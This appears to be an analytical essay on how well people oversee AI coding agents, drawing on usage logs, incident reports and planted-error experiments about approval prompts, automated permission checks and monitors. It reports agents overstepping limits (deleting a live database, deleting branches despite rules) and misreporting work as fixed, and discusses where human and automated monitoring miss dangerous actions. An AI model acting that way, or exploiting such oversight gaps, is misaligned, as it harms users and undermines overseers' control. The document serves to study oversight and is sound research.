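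These diaries were retrospective, so they still relied on memory. The engineers checked each other's entries, and the researchers compared them with project records. These checks probably corrected mistakes about events, but a colleague's review might also discourage someone from writing "I approved this without looking". The published account contains little about individual approvals. A diary would be better for studying them if programmers answered questions each evening about three or four approvals picked at random from that day's trace.

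People may also want to look careful, especially to an interviewer from their own company, so here too their admissions are better evidence than their claims of care. The 20.6% who say they approve by default probably do, and others may do the same without saying so. The 47.7% who say they read carefully probably include some who usually don't. Experiments with planted errors show that even sincere confidence poorly predicts whether people catch faults.

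The way people are asked also affects how much understanding they report. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the 18 interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The groups were different, but it is also easier to tick "full understanding" than to explain what an agent did to a researcher who can ask follow-up questions.

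Volunteers are probably unusual in other ways. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid participants for their interviews and survey through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Payment can attract fraudulent responses. Wu, Wermke and colleagues offered $6 and received 583 submissions, of which they kept 203. They removed duplicates, five respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models, and one whose written answer began "A strong survey response would be:". They also excluded 251 submissions for being too fast. Many of those 251 were probably fraudulent, but the rule could also have removed real developers who rush through forms and may rush through approval prompts too.

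## What usage logs and incident reports show

A product's usage log records each click as it happens, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. It covers far more people than a survey could reach, and most of them aren't thinking about being studied, but it doesn't record why they clicked.

### How often people approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Code approved 97% of its approval prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post, and concluded that many were "clicking through reflexively". The software blogger Simon Willison agreed, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real". It may well be, but a 97% approval rate isn't good evidence for it. The rate may have risen because people became less careful, but also because the agent proposed fewer bad commands or the mix of users changed.

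Suppose a programmer answers 1,000 prompts and should refuse 30 of them. If she judges every prompt correctly, she approves 97%. A colleague who refuses 30 of the same prompts at random also approves 97%. Each of his refusals has only a 3% chance of blocking a bad command, so he blocks 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 bad commands on average and has about a 40% chance of blocking none.

| Reviewer | Bad commands refused (of 30) | Harmless commands refused (of 970) | Approval rate |
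|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every prompt correctly | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half the bad commands | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | About 1 | About 29 | 97% |

The refusal rate adds two things together:

refusal rate = (share of prompts that are bad × share of those caught) + (share that are harmless × share of those refused)

An approval rate from a usage log is weak evidence of how well people review unless somebody independently finds out how many of the commands were bad. If someone approved 970 of 1,000 prompts and only two were dangerous, at least 28 of the 30 refusals must have been for some other reason, such as preferring a different approach. If 100 of the prompts deserved refusal, the same person must have missed at least 70. Clinical override rates have the same problem.

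An average approval rate can also combine people who behave very differently. If 70% of prompts go to people who approve everything and the rest go to people who refuse one in ten, the overall approval rate is again 97%.

A reviewer can evaluate every request and still approve nearly all of them. When Anthropic tried its automated check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions, the check approved 99.6%. It also blocked 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

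### Why people reject so many plans

Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This is good evidence that people don't simply approve whatever Claude Code shows them, but weaker evidence that they review plans more carefully than commands.

People could reject far more plans than commands even if they gave both the same attention, because they may have more opinions about plans. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer may care how long a lockout lasts but not which command runs the tests. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already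 under way.

### Signs of attention in browser warnings

Browser makers had to interpret similar numbers long before there were coding agents. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed about 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to people who had agreed to share usage data. They measured the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the website:

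| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The highest rate is almost ten times the lowest, so people do not ignore all warnings alike. The first two kinds were almost always correct, so clicking through them nearly always exposed the person to danger. Identity warnings often had innocent causes, such as a badly configured website, so continuing could be sensible. Approval prompts are similar to identity warnings because most of the commands that need approval are harmless.

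The gap between the browsers on identity warnings also shows how product design can distort a rate. By default, Firefox remembered when someone accepted a site and didn't warn them again, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits a second site nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior.

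They also looked for signs that people were paying attention. Of the people who continued past Chrome's identity warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. People opened the explanation on only 1.6% of these warnings. But the content of the warning seemed to matter, since people continued past 82% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer and 57% of those about an expired certificate.

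The same measures could help with approval prompts. Someone who refuses at random will refuse `npm test` as often as a command that deletes a folder, while someone who reads the commands should refuse the deletion more often. Anthropic's 97% combines all these commands. Reading times and opened details would help too, but they need interpretation, because half a second can be enough to read a familiar command, and a prompt may stay open for ten minutes only because the programmer has left the desk. Researchers could watch a small group of users at work, learn what different response times usually mean, and then apply this to the log. They would still need to know which commands were dangerous before they could say how many of those people caught.

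Being observed can make people look less careful than they usually are. In two laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt review, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through Firefox identity warnings, while people in the field study clicked through similar warnings 33% of the time. Later changes to the wording may explain part of the difference. But in one of the laboratory studies, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. People who approve a dangerous command in front of a researcher may therefore be more careful on their own machines.

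### Prompts that never appear

An approval rate covers only the prompts people see, and many Claude Code users have written rules that reduce that number. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules such as `python:*`, which allows any Python program and therefore almost anything. The share of active users with a very broad rule is 48% if those two percentages are of all active users, or about 24% if they are of those who wrote rules.

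62% of users had at some point bypassed all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 62% includes people who allowed only one harmless command, so the share who gave up on checking is lower. Some of the bypassed sessions may have run on isolated machines.

"Don't ask again" affects the approval rate much as Firefox's memory did. It removes prompts for commands that people would have kept approving, so the approval rate among the remaining prompts should fall. Someone who refuses 3 prompts out of 100 has an approval rate of 97%. If she had set a rule that removed 80 of the routine prompts, she would have refused 3 out of 20, and her rate would have been 85% even though she was just as careful. So an approval rate can rise or fall because people changed their settings.

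### Harm with manual and automated approval

Clicks are weak evidence of whether oversight works, so it helps to measure how often harm gets through. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where the automated check made the decisions. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

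This is better evidence than an approval rate because it concerns outcomes, but the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automated ones. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automated ones would contain serious harm. The automated check would look worse whenever the system flagged automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the flagging rates.

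Users also chose between manual and automated sessions. People with access to live databases may prefer to approve commands themselves, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, so manual sessions may have offered more chances to do serious damage. Automated sessions may run longer, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. Even in a manual session, a person may not have approved a harmful action, because a broad rule may have allowed it without a prompt.

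The model's grades could also be wrong. The model had to decide from the transcript whether the user had asked for an action, which is hard when the request was as vague as "clean up old branches". Errors equally common in both kinds of session probably wouldn't create the gap, but the model may have made more errors in one kind than in the other. Anthropic also ran a trial with 1,053 paid testers, which avoids several of these problems because every tester saw a dangerous command.

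### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by level of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

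These figures could mean that people check less as they get used to the agent. Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users change their method: they stop approving each action and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns proceed without intervening.

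The switch to auto-approve could explain the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use auto-approve. The first rate is lower because they can object by refusing a prompt. If 20% of turns are on auto-approve, people interrupt 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% of turns overall. If 40% are, they interrupt 9%. In this example, people use auto-approve more often but behave the same way in each mode. This would fit Anthropic's view that interruptions replace refusals, but it wouldn't mean that experienced users catch more mistakes. Publishing the interruption rate for each mode would show whether the example is realistic.

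Anthropic acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them, and new users started with manual approval because it was the default. The experienced users were also unusually active. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then.

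Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In a model's classification, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% came when the person already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupted to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

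People seem to correct an agent mostly after it has stopped. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of session logs from public projects. Users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. In one example, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken. Waiting for the result is often reasonable when a turn lasts 45 seconds, so a low interruption rate is weak evidence of neglect, but waiting is dangerous if the agent might do something irreversible in that time.

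Pushback is also an imperfect measure of oversight. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted, but they counted an episode only if the user objected in the conversation. Their count therefore omits mistakes that users missed or fixed by hand without mentioning them, and an attentive user will appear to have more trouble than an inattentive one using the same agent. The rate of these episodes declined over time, which could mean that agents improved or that people objected less.

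### Who was checking when files were lost

Public accident reports can supply some of what a log leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of mishandled files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. User review was a factor in 105 of them. The user had auto-approved the action in 80 reports, and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some reports in both groups.

Auto-approve played a part in 28% of the reports, but accident reports can't show whether a setting is risky unless we also know how common it is. Anthropic found auto-approve in use in 20% to 40% of Claude Code sessions, depending on the user's experience, so it would appear in about that share of accidents even if it made no difference to the risk. This comparison is very rough, because the 290 reports cover 13 products and many may not mention the user's settings.

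*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classes 158 of the 290 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, also separates harm from demonstrations. It counts as real harm a case in which a coding agent on Replit, a software-building platform, reportedly deleted a live database. It lists an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as a demonstration, because no harm to customers was documented.

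Incident reports are most useful for showing how an accident happened. One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. That made sense for the job, but the protection stayed off afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A count of auto-approved actions would not show that the user had turned the protection off for an earlier job.

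People are more likely to report a disaster than a small mistake, so incident reports can overstate the share of agents' failures that are serious. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues, confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical. The reports also omit harm that nobody notices, and even costly mistakes can take months to notice. One developer in the study asked an agent to set up a cloud database and discovered only six months later, from a $2,400 bill, that it had chosen a far more expensive one than the job needed.

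### When people noticed

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. Nobody reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred.

The zero is almost no evidence of how often people catch problems in advance, because Yan included only episodes in which something with real consequences had already happened. A programmer who reads a prompt, sees that the command would delete the wrong folder and clicks "No" has no accident to report. To study such catches, researchers need records of what people refused. Anthropic's 52 test cases came partly from actions that its employees had denied, but Anthropic used them to test the automated check, not the employees.

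The episodes give better evidence about what happens after someone notices. Interventions fully contained the problem in six cases, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the rest, people didn't intervene or the outcome was unknown. One person typed "STOP" when Google's Gemini CLI agent began making edits they hadn't asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then tried to undo its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking for any. A log that counted interruptions would record this as successful oversight.

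Sometimes people had good reason to think they were protected. Another Gemini CLI user wrote rules forbidding the agent to delete branches and confirmed that all 14 rules were active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. In 17 of the 30 episodes, the protection worked as designed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project subfolder. The agent loaded them only when it opened a file with one particular tool, so they had no effect when it edited files through shell commands. The user found out days later, after a damaged file had reached the backups.

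## Experiments with planted errors

When a programmer approves a faulty change, her approval looks the same in a usage log as a correct one, and if she never hears of the change again, there is no accident report either. Researchers can count the faults people miss, as well as those they catch, by planting the faults themselves or by using tasks whose answers they already know.

### Following a silent defect through a check

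Dissanayake and colleagues used their 12 interviews to design an experiment with planted errors. Interviewees had often judged AI work by whether it visibly ran, so the researchers wanted to see what people do when faulty code appears to work.

Thirty-six people who knew some Python worked on six short tasks, such as adding up what each member of a club owes. An agent wrote the code straight into the file. Participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent, and the code had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could move on. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed the checks for another, and contained a silent defect, meaning one that the checks did not catch, for the third.

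The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks, and traced how far each participant got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by another route, mainly by inspecting the code, which makes 28 in all, or 39%.

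The largest group of failures, 23 tasks, came from checks that were too general. Participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In the club task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example nor a sensible test of a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero. In five tasks, people produced output that exposed the defect but misread it. A log that counted checks would have recorded some extra care in 92% of these tasks.

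The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only one in 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one booking. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. One said they had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". The first round is probably closer to ordinary work, where people have less reason to expect a trap.

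### Confidence, time and pulse

People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. Participants who generally rated themselves higher were not measurably more thorough than those who rated themselves lower.

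Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the successful tasks (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated a lack of typing as inattention could easily flag people who were successfully resolving the defect.

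Smart glasses tracked where participants looked, and a watch recorded their pulse and breathing. Neither measure reliably indicated good oversight. Across all participants, people's eyes came to rest less often per minute in successful tasks, but among the 16 people with one success and one failure, the pattern reversed. The watch readings didn't distinguish successes from failures, but they were averaged over whole tasks, which could hide a brief moment of alarm.

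Some interviewees said that an obvious AI failure made them pay attention again. The experiment gives only weak support for a lasting effect. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. The paper's overall rates also imply 14 fixes after a failure, while these two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

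### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger experiment on approval prompts. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the text had changed.

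The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts also show how often each caught what the other missed:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Combining the testers with the check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, so a person who reviews like these testers adds very little protection to the check. The testers refused 6 of the commands that got past the check. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16.

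Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, the late group may have been less careful from the start.

The testers also had little reason to be careful. They weren't working on their own projects, and refusing a command might only have delayed the end of a paid session. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the programming tasks "felt low stakes". On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a precise estimate of how people behave in this setting, but a poor guide to how a programmer treats her company's live database.

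Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and promotes long stretches of uninterrupted work. According to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said publicly a month earlier that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", and that the company would soon publish its evaluations. She may already have seen the data. The gap is too large to be explained by a slight bias in recording the answers. The choice of commands matters more, because a company could make its check look good by testing it on the kind of commands it was built to block. The announcement doesn't explain how the commands were chosen.

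It also leaves out how often the testers and the check stopped harmless commands during the trial. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

### Ability and willingness to refuse

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two reasons someone might miss a fault. The person may be unable to tell bad commands from good ones, or may be able to tell them apart but refuse a command only when almost certain it is bad.

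The theory assumes that every command makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Bad commands arouse more suspicion than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so she has to pick a level above which she will refuse. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. It is zero if she can't tell them apart. Response bias is her tendency to favour one answer. It is usually measured by the criterion, c, which is how far her cut-off lies from the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means she leans towards approving.

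Both follow from the hit rate (the share of bad commands she refuses) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless ones she refuses). The function z turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

To illustrate, we can combine the testers' hit rate of 13.6% with a false-alarm rate of 3%, borrowed from the refusals in Claude Code's usage logs. The z values are −1.10 and −1.88, so d′ is about 0.8 and c about 1.5. A reviewer with the same d′ and no bias would catch 65% of the dangerous commands but also refuse 35% of the harmless ones. On these figures, the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, and their reluctance to refuse made them miss many more of the dangerous ones.

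These figures mix two groups, though. The 3% comes from real users, and some of their refusals were presumably correct. If the testers refused 1% of harmless commands, their d′ would be 1.2, and if they refused 10% it would be 0.2, which is close to guessing. Without knowing that rate, we also can't explain the fall from 17% to 5% over a session. People might have stopped reading, in which case a clearer prompt would do little, or they might have become less willing to interrupt.

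### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of error. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the person's request, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

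One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the participant. People in the third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the assistant could always go ahead, had to ask first, or was never allowed to.

Participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaches and refused 5.9% of the necessary actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. They did much better than Anthropic's testers seem to have done, judging by the combined figures. But they read plain descriptions such as "Read recent bank transactions" rather than shell commands, and they had only 18 to review.

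People who wrote their own rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaches. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaches they saw. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group. None of the necessary actions involved private data, so a "never" rule for private data would not have blocked any of them, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". Some also approved actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan can't say why this group approved more. Writing rules may have made people feel protected.

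Yan added 19 people to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The definition of overreach matters more, because a planted error is a known fault only if the participants would agree that it is one. One of the seven actions counted as overreach was calling the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 30 allowed the call, and many of them probably thought it was helpful. Excluding the call raises this group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%.

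### Finding errors in long traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, on whether a better display of the trace helps people find mistakes. The agent made the mistakes itself, and the researchers checked the answers against ones they had worked out or taken from a published test.

In the first study, participants used a web-browsing agent for everyday tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

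The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' reasons are more informative than these percentages. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and a flowchart encourages that impression.

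For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. When they correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, which was not a meaningful improvement. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from no longer rejecting two correct answers. The new display also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect this was because a green tick appeared beside a requirement whenever the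 agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

Participants could look things up online, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several admitted they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Why people miss rare faults

Half the answers in that last study were wrong, and 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreaches. In real use, a programmer might see one dangerous command in 500. In laboratory searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

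Part of the reason is that refusing becomes a worse bet. If nearly every command is harmless, a slightly suspicious one is probably harmless too. Signal detection theory gives the cut-off that keeps the total cost of mistakes as low as possible:

best c = ln[(harmless commands / bad commands) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

The table applies this to a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8, like the people who approved every action in Yan's study. She is equally good at telling commands apart in every row:

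| Bad commands | Share caught if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Share caught if a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.5% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows why stakes matter so much in these experiments. A tester who loses nothing by approving a dangerous command has even less reason to refuse it than in the middle column. The table also holds only if she keeps reading every command with the same care. If she has stopped reading them after months of harmless prompts, her sensitivity falls as well.

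Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players were warned to expect them. The average player caught two in three, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers caught. The comparison is loose, because the gap could be due to how common the threats were, the warning, the different commands or the kind of person who plays such a game.

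Players didn't read everything, even though they expected threats. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 65% approved. The trace just above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside address. Players also blocked harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

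If rarity is the problem, showing people only the suspicious actions should help. Yan's second group is a small test of this. After the model had removed eight necessary actions, overreaches made up 70% of what participants saw, compared with 39% for the people who reviewed every action. The theory predicts that the second group would refuse more, but they blocked slightly fewer overreaches, 54% against 60%. Ten prompts may be too few for anyone to notice how common overreaches are, and the interface may not have made clear that a model had already picked these actions out.

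### Automated approval becomes the default

The trial was part of Anthropic's case for changing Claude Code's default mode. The automated check, which the company calls auto mode, began as a preview in March 2026 and opened to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. Large organisations had to opt in at first. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

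When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The check also sets aside very broad "always" rules, so a user who once allowed every Python program gets some protection back.

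Evidence from outside the trial makes the change easier to justify. In Anthropic's earlier test on its own staff's sessions, 83% of overreaches were blocked but only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so the high rate did not come from blocking everything. These rates give a d′ of about 3.6, twice that of the people asked to approve each action in Yan's study, though the actions were very different and Anthropic's test included only 52 overreaches.

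When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Yan cites another test in which automated permission systems were given deliberately ambiguous instructions and missed some actions that went too far. A vague request such as "clean up old branches" is a good reason to involve the person who made it, because she knows what she meant.

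Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, although it has just reported that human reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. But someone who decides to supervise a change to her company's database knows that it matters and has chosen the moment, unlike a tester who meets one bad prompt without warning. The trial doesn't show how well she would do. If she switches back to manual approval, she also loses the check, so she would need to be much more careful than the testers for the switch to make her safer. She would be safer with both, provided she examined each command before seeing the check's verdict.

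### What experiments and benchmarks leave out

None of these participants risked losing customers or having to explain a mistake to colleagues. Responsibility for the work would probably make people more careful, but other pressures at work could easily make them less careful. The studies had time limits but no client deadlines, and participants mostly dealt with one task at a time, while a programmer may have to switch between several agents. So it is unclear whether the experiments make oversight look better or worse than it is.

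The researchers also mostly chose which prompts people would see. At work, someone who would refuse a dangerous command in a laboratory may have written a rule months ago that lets it run without a prompt. Others might do badly in the laboratory but keep their agents on machines where mistakes can do no harm.

Monitoring benchmarks have no human participants. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on whether they could find decisions that a user ought to check. For one part, the researchers made 500 changes to working programs, each of which altered a documented behaviour but still passed the existing tests. These changes are similar to silent defects, on a larger scale. Even with a tool that organised the evidence, the best model scored 0.61 out of 1 for identifying the code responsible.

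Another part uses 100 real coding sessions and treats users' later objections as the correct answers. It therefore leaves out faults that nobody noticed, which are the ones people most need help with. The researchers can score whether a model points to the right decision, but not whether a busy programmer would open the warning, understand it and act on it. They also describe five research tasks in which a coding agent raised problems with the user only after the researchers added their monitor. This shows a plausible use for the monitor, but five chosen cases can't show how often people would benefit.

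Field studies rarely have a known right answer, which gives researchers who run experiments a strong reply to complaints about realism. Kawakami and colleagues' visits to the child-abuse hotline had this limit, for example.

Researchers can combine the two by planting harmless faults in real work. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. A software company could use Anthropic's method on volunteers' own projects by changing the text of an occasional prompt without making it dangerous to approve. Volunteers would see these prompts amid the deadlines, interruptions and personal settings that a laboratory removes. But they would have to agree in advance, and people who know that some prompts are tests may read all of them more carefully.
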